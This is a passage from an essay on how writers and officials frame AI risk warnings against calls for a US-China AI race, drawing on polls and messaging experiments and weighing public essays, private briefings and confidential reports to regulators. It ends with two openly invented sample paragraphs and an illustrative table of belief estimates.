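This openness also made the sentence easy to agree with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed with the sentence. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. We can't tell from either figure whether the people who agreed wanted a treaty, a pause or a faster American programme.

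### What experiments can tell a writer

The ideal experiment would give some people a warning, others a call to race and others both, and then observe what they did about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came fairly close. AI experts each read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- a summary by the AI researcher Stuart Russell of fears about AI's goals
- an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
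- part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction

The experiment was designed to compare arguments for AI safety, so it doesn't isolate the effect of talking about a race. The passages also differ in author, date and vividness. If Aschenbrenner's readers reacted differently from Russell's, any of these differences could be the reason.

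An experiment from before ChatGPT tested short messages about an arms race with China on the American public. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of the messages did little to change people's preferences, but one produced a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. People who read that message were also more likely to treat the two policies they were asked about as alternatives rather than support both. So wording can matter, but most changes of wording may have little effect.

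*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that people who thought AI riskier were also more supportive of regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation. This could mean that warnings increase support for such regulation, but cautious people may simply be inclined towards both views. The survey is also relevant to which policy to propose alongside a warning. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and American respondents had no clear preference, so support for an international body is weakest in the two countries it would most need to include.

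RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the American public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in an April 2026 poll, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These findings are compatible, because people may want both leadership and safety but choose safety when they have to give one up. A writer who mentions only leadership doesn't present readers with that choice.

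Political party matters too. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. The same sentence about China could therefore appeal to some readers and annoy others.

None of these studies measured what a developer's executives or senior officials would do after hearing a warning, and there are good reasons to doubt they would respond like the public. A voter loses nothing by telling a pollster that China can have the lead, but an official who acts on that view may lose an election, and an executive may lose the company. Officials and executives also hear from lobbyists and rivals every week, which could easily outweigh one well-worded warning. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a disconnect between how voters and people in power see the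 AI race. A group that campaigns for artists' rights commissioned the poll behind the article, but the gap is what one would expect if the people who would gain most from winning the race are also the most focused on winning it.

### Who hears it

A public essay reaches nearly everyone, including the companies and governments the writer might prefer not to excite. It can't leak, though others can retell it badly, as Guterres did. Its great advantage is that everyone reads the same text, so critics can correct it and a Chinese official can see exactly what Americans have been told. That helps with a problem Ó hÉigeartaigh raises in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had held vastly different ideas of how destructive the weapons were.

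A private briefing reaches a few officials, usually in one government, and leaves out anyone who might contradict the speaker. When Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", no Chinese scientist or independent expert could answer him in public. The New Yorker later reported the story. Such a leak can do more damage than an essay, because the rival learns what was claimed and that somebody wanted it kept quiet. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was also private. Briefings suit people who want a government to start a project, and someone who wants restraint should probably save them for details that would be dangerous to publish.

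Confidential reports to a regulator reach people who may have the power to slow a developer down, but not the public, other countries or competing developers. Keeping competitors uninformed may be useful, since in the model by Armstrong and colleagues rivals take more risks when they know how capable they all are. But the reports would contain exact figures and methods, which are much more valuable to steal than an essay, and Soviet spies obtained even Britain's secret MAUD report on the atomic bomb. The regulator's own government may also want to win the race, and could use the figures to decide which company to help. Even if nothing leaks, voters and legislators can't press for limits on something they don't know about.

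Publishing results late, or only as an average across companies, is a compromise that shows the public the trend without giving competitors a current figure for each company. But companies can still learn about each other from an average. Suppose a regulator announces that AI has made three developers' research 1.6 times faster on average. A developer whose own figure is 1.2 can work out that the other two average 1.8, and may panic. If there were only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. Publishing a broad range instead of an exact average would reveal less. Delay gives more protection when progress is fast, but it also leaves the public further behind. If AI is improving twice as quickly as before, a report that is six months late misses as much progress as one that was a year late used to.

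The best arrangement is probably to publish the conclusion and share the methods in confidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic ended up roughly this way, although Anthropic's redactions made the conclusion hard to check. An independent reviewer, rather than the company, should decide what to redact.

### The same finding, written twice

Take METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably thanks mostly to AI's own help. An invented call to race might present it like this:

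> AI is now building AI. An American company has doubled its pace, and most of the gain comes from its own models. Whoever completes this loop first will have a permanent lead. Beijing is racing to get there. Washington must remove every obstacle in our developers' way.

An equally invented warning could use the same finding:

> One developer's models are improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, probably because AI now helps to build them. The estimate is rough, and the acceleration may not last. If it continues, people will have less time to find faults in systems that their makers already struggle to control, and being first would not remove those faults. Chinese companies are competing hard, but the Chinese government's main AI plan is about using AI in ordinary industries. Congress should make developers report their pace to a regulator, and offer China talks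 on how each side could verify a slowdown.

The call to race depends on several separate beliefs, which the forum post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recommends examining one at a time. One is that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that there is no urgent need to race if rivals aren't planning to build AGI quickly. The winner must also be able to control what it builds. Suppose an official starts out undecided about all three, and treats them as independent. With made-up numbers, the two texts might change the official's mind as follows:

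| Belief | Before reading | After the call to race | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI would give a decisive lead | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| A rival is racing to build it | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Whoever builds it can control it | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All three are true | 12.5% | 32% | 7.5% |

The call to race more than doubles the official's estimate of how likely the case for racing is to hold, though it gives the official no information about control. The warning lowers that estimate, even though the news of the speed-up also makes a decisive lead seem more plausible.

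The warning could still backfire. If the official took the speed-up as proof that a decisive lead was coming, and assumed that China would see the same news and start to race, the official's confidence in each of those beliefs might rise to 80%. The official would then put the chance that all three beliefs were true at 16%, which is higher than before, despite now doubting that anyone could control the AI. The proposal matters most in this case. If the prospect of verification persuaded the official that China would probably hold back, and confidence in the second belief fell to 40%, the combined chance would drop to 8%.

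Few senior officials will read either paragraph in full. An aide may shorten the warning to "AI has doubled the pace of AI research", which could also open the call to race. The aide is less likely to leave out the danger and the request if the writer puts them in the same sentence as the number: "AI is improving twice as fast as before and its makers can't reliably control it, so they should have to report their progress to a regulator."
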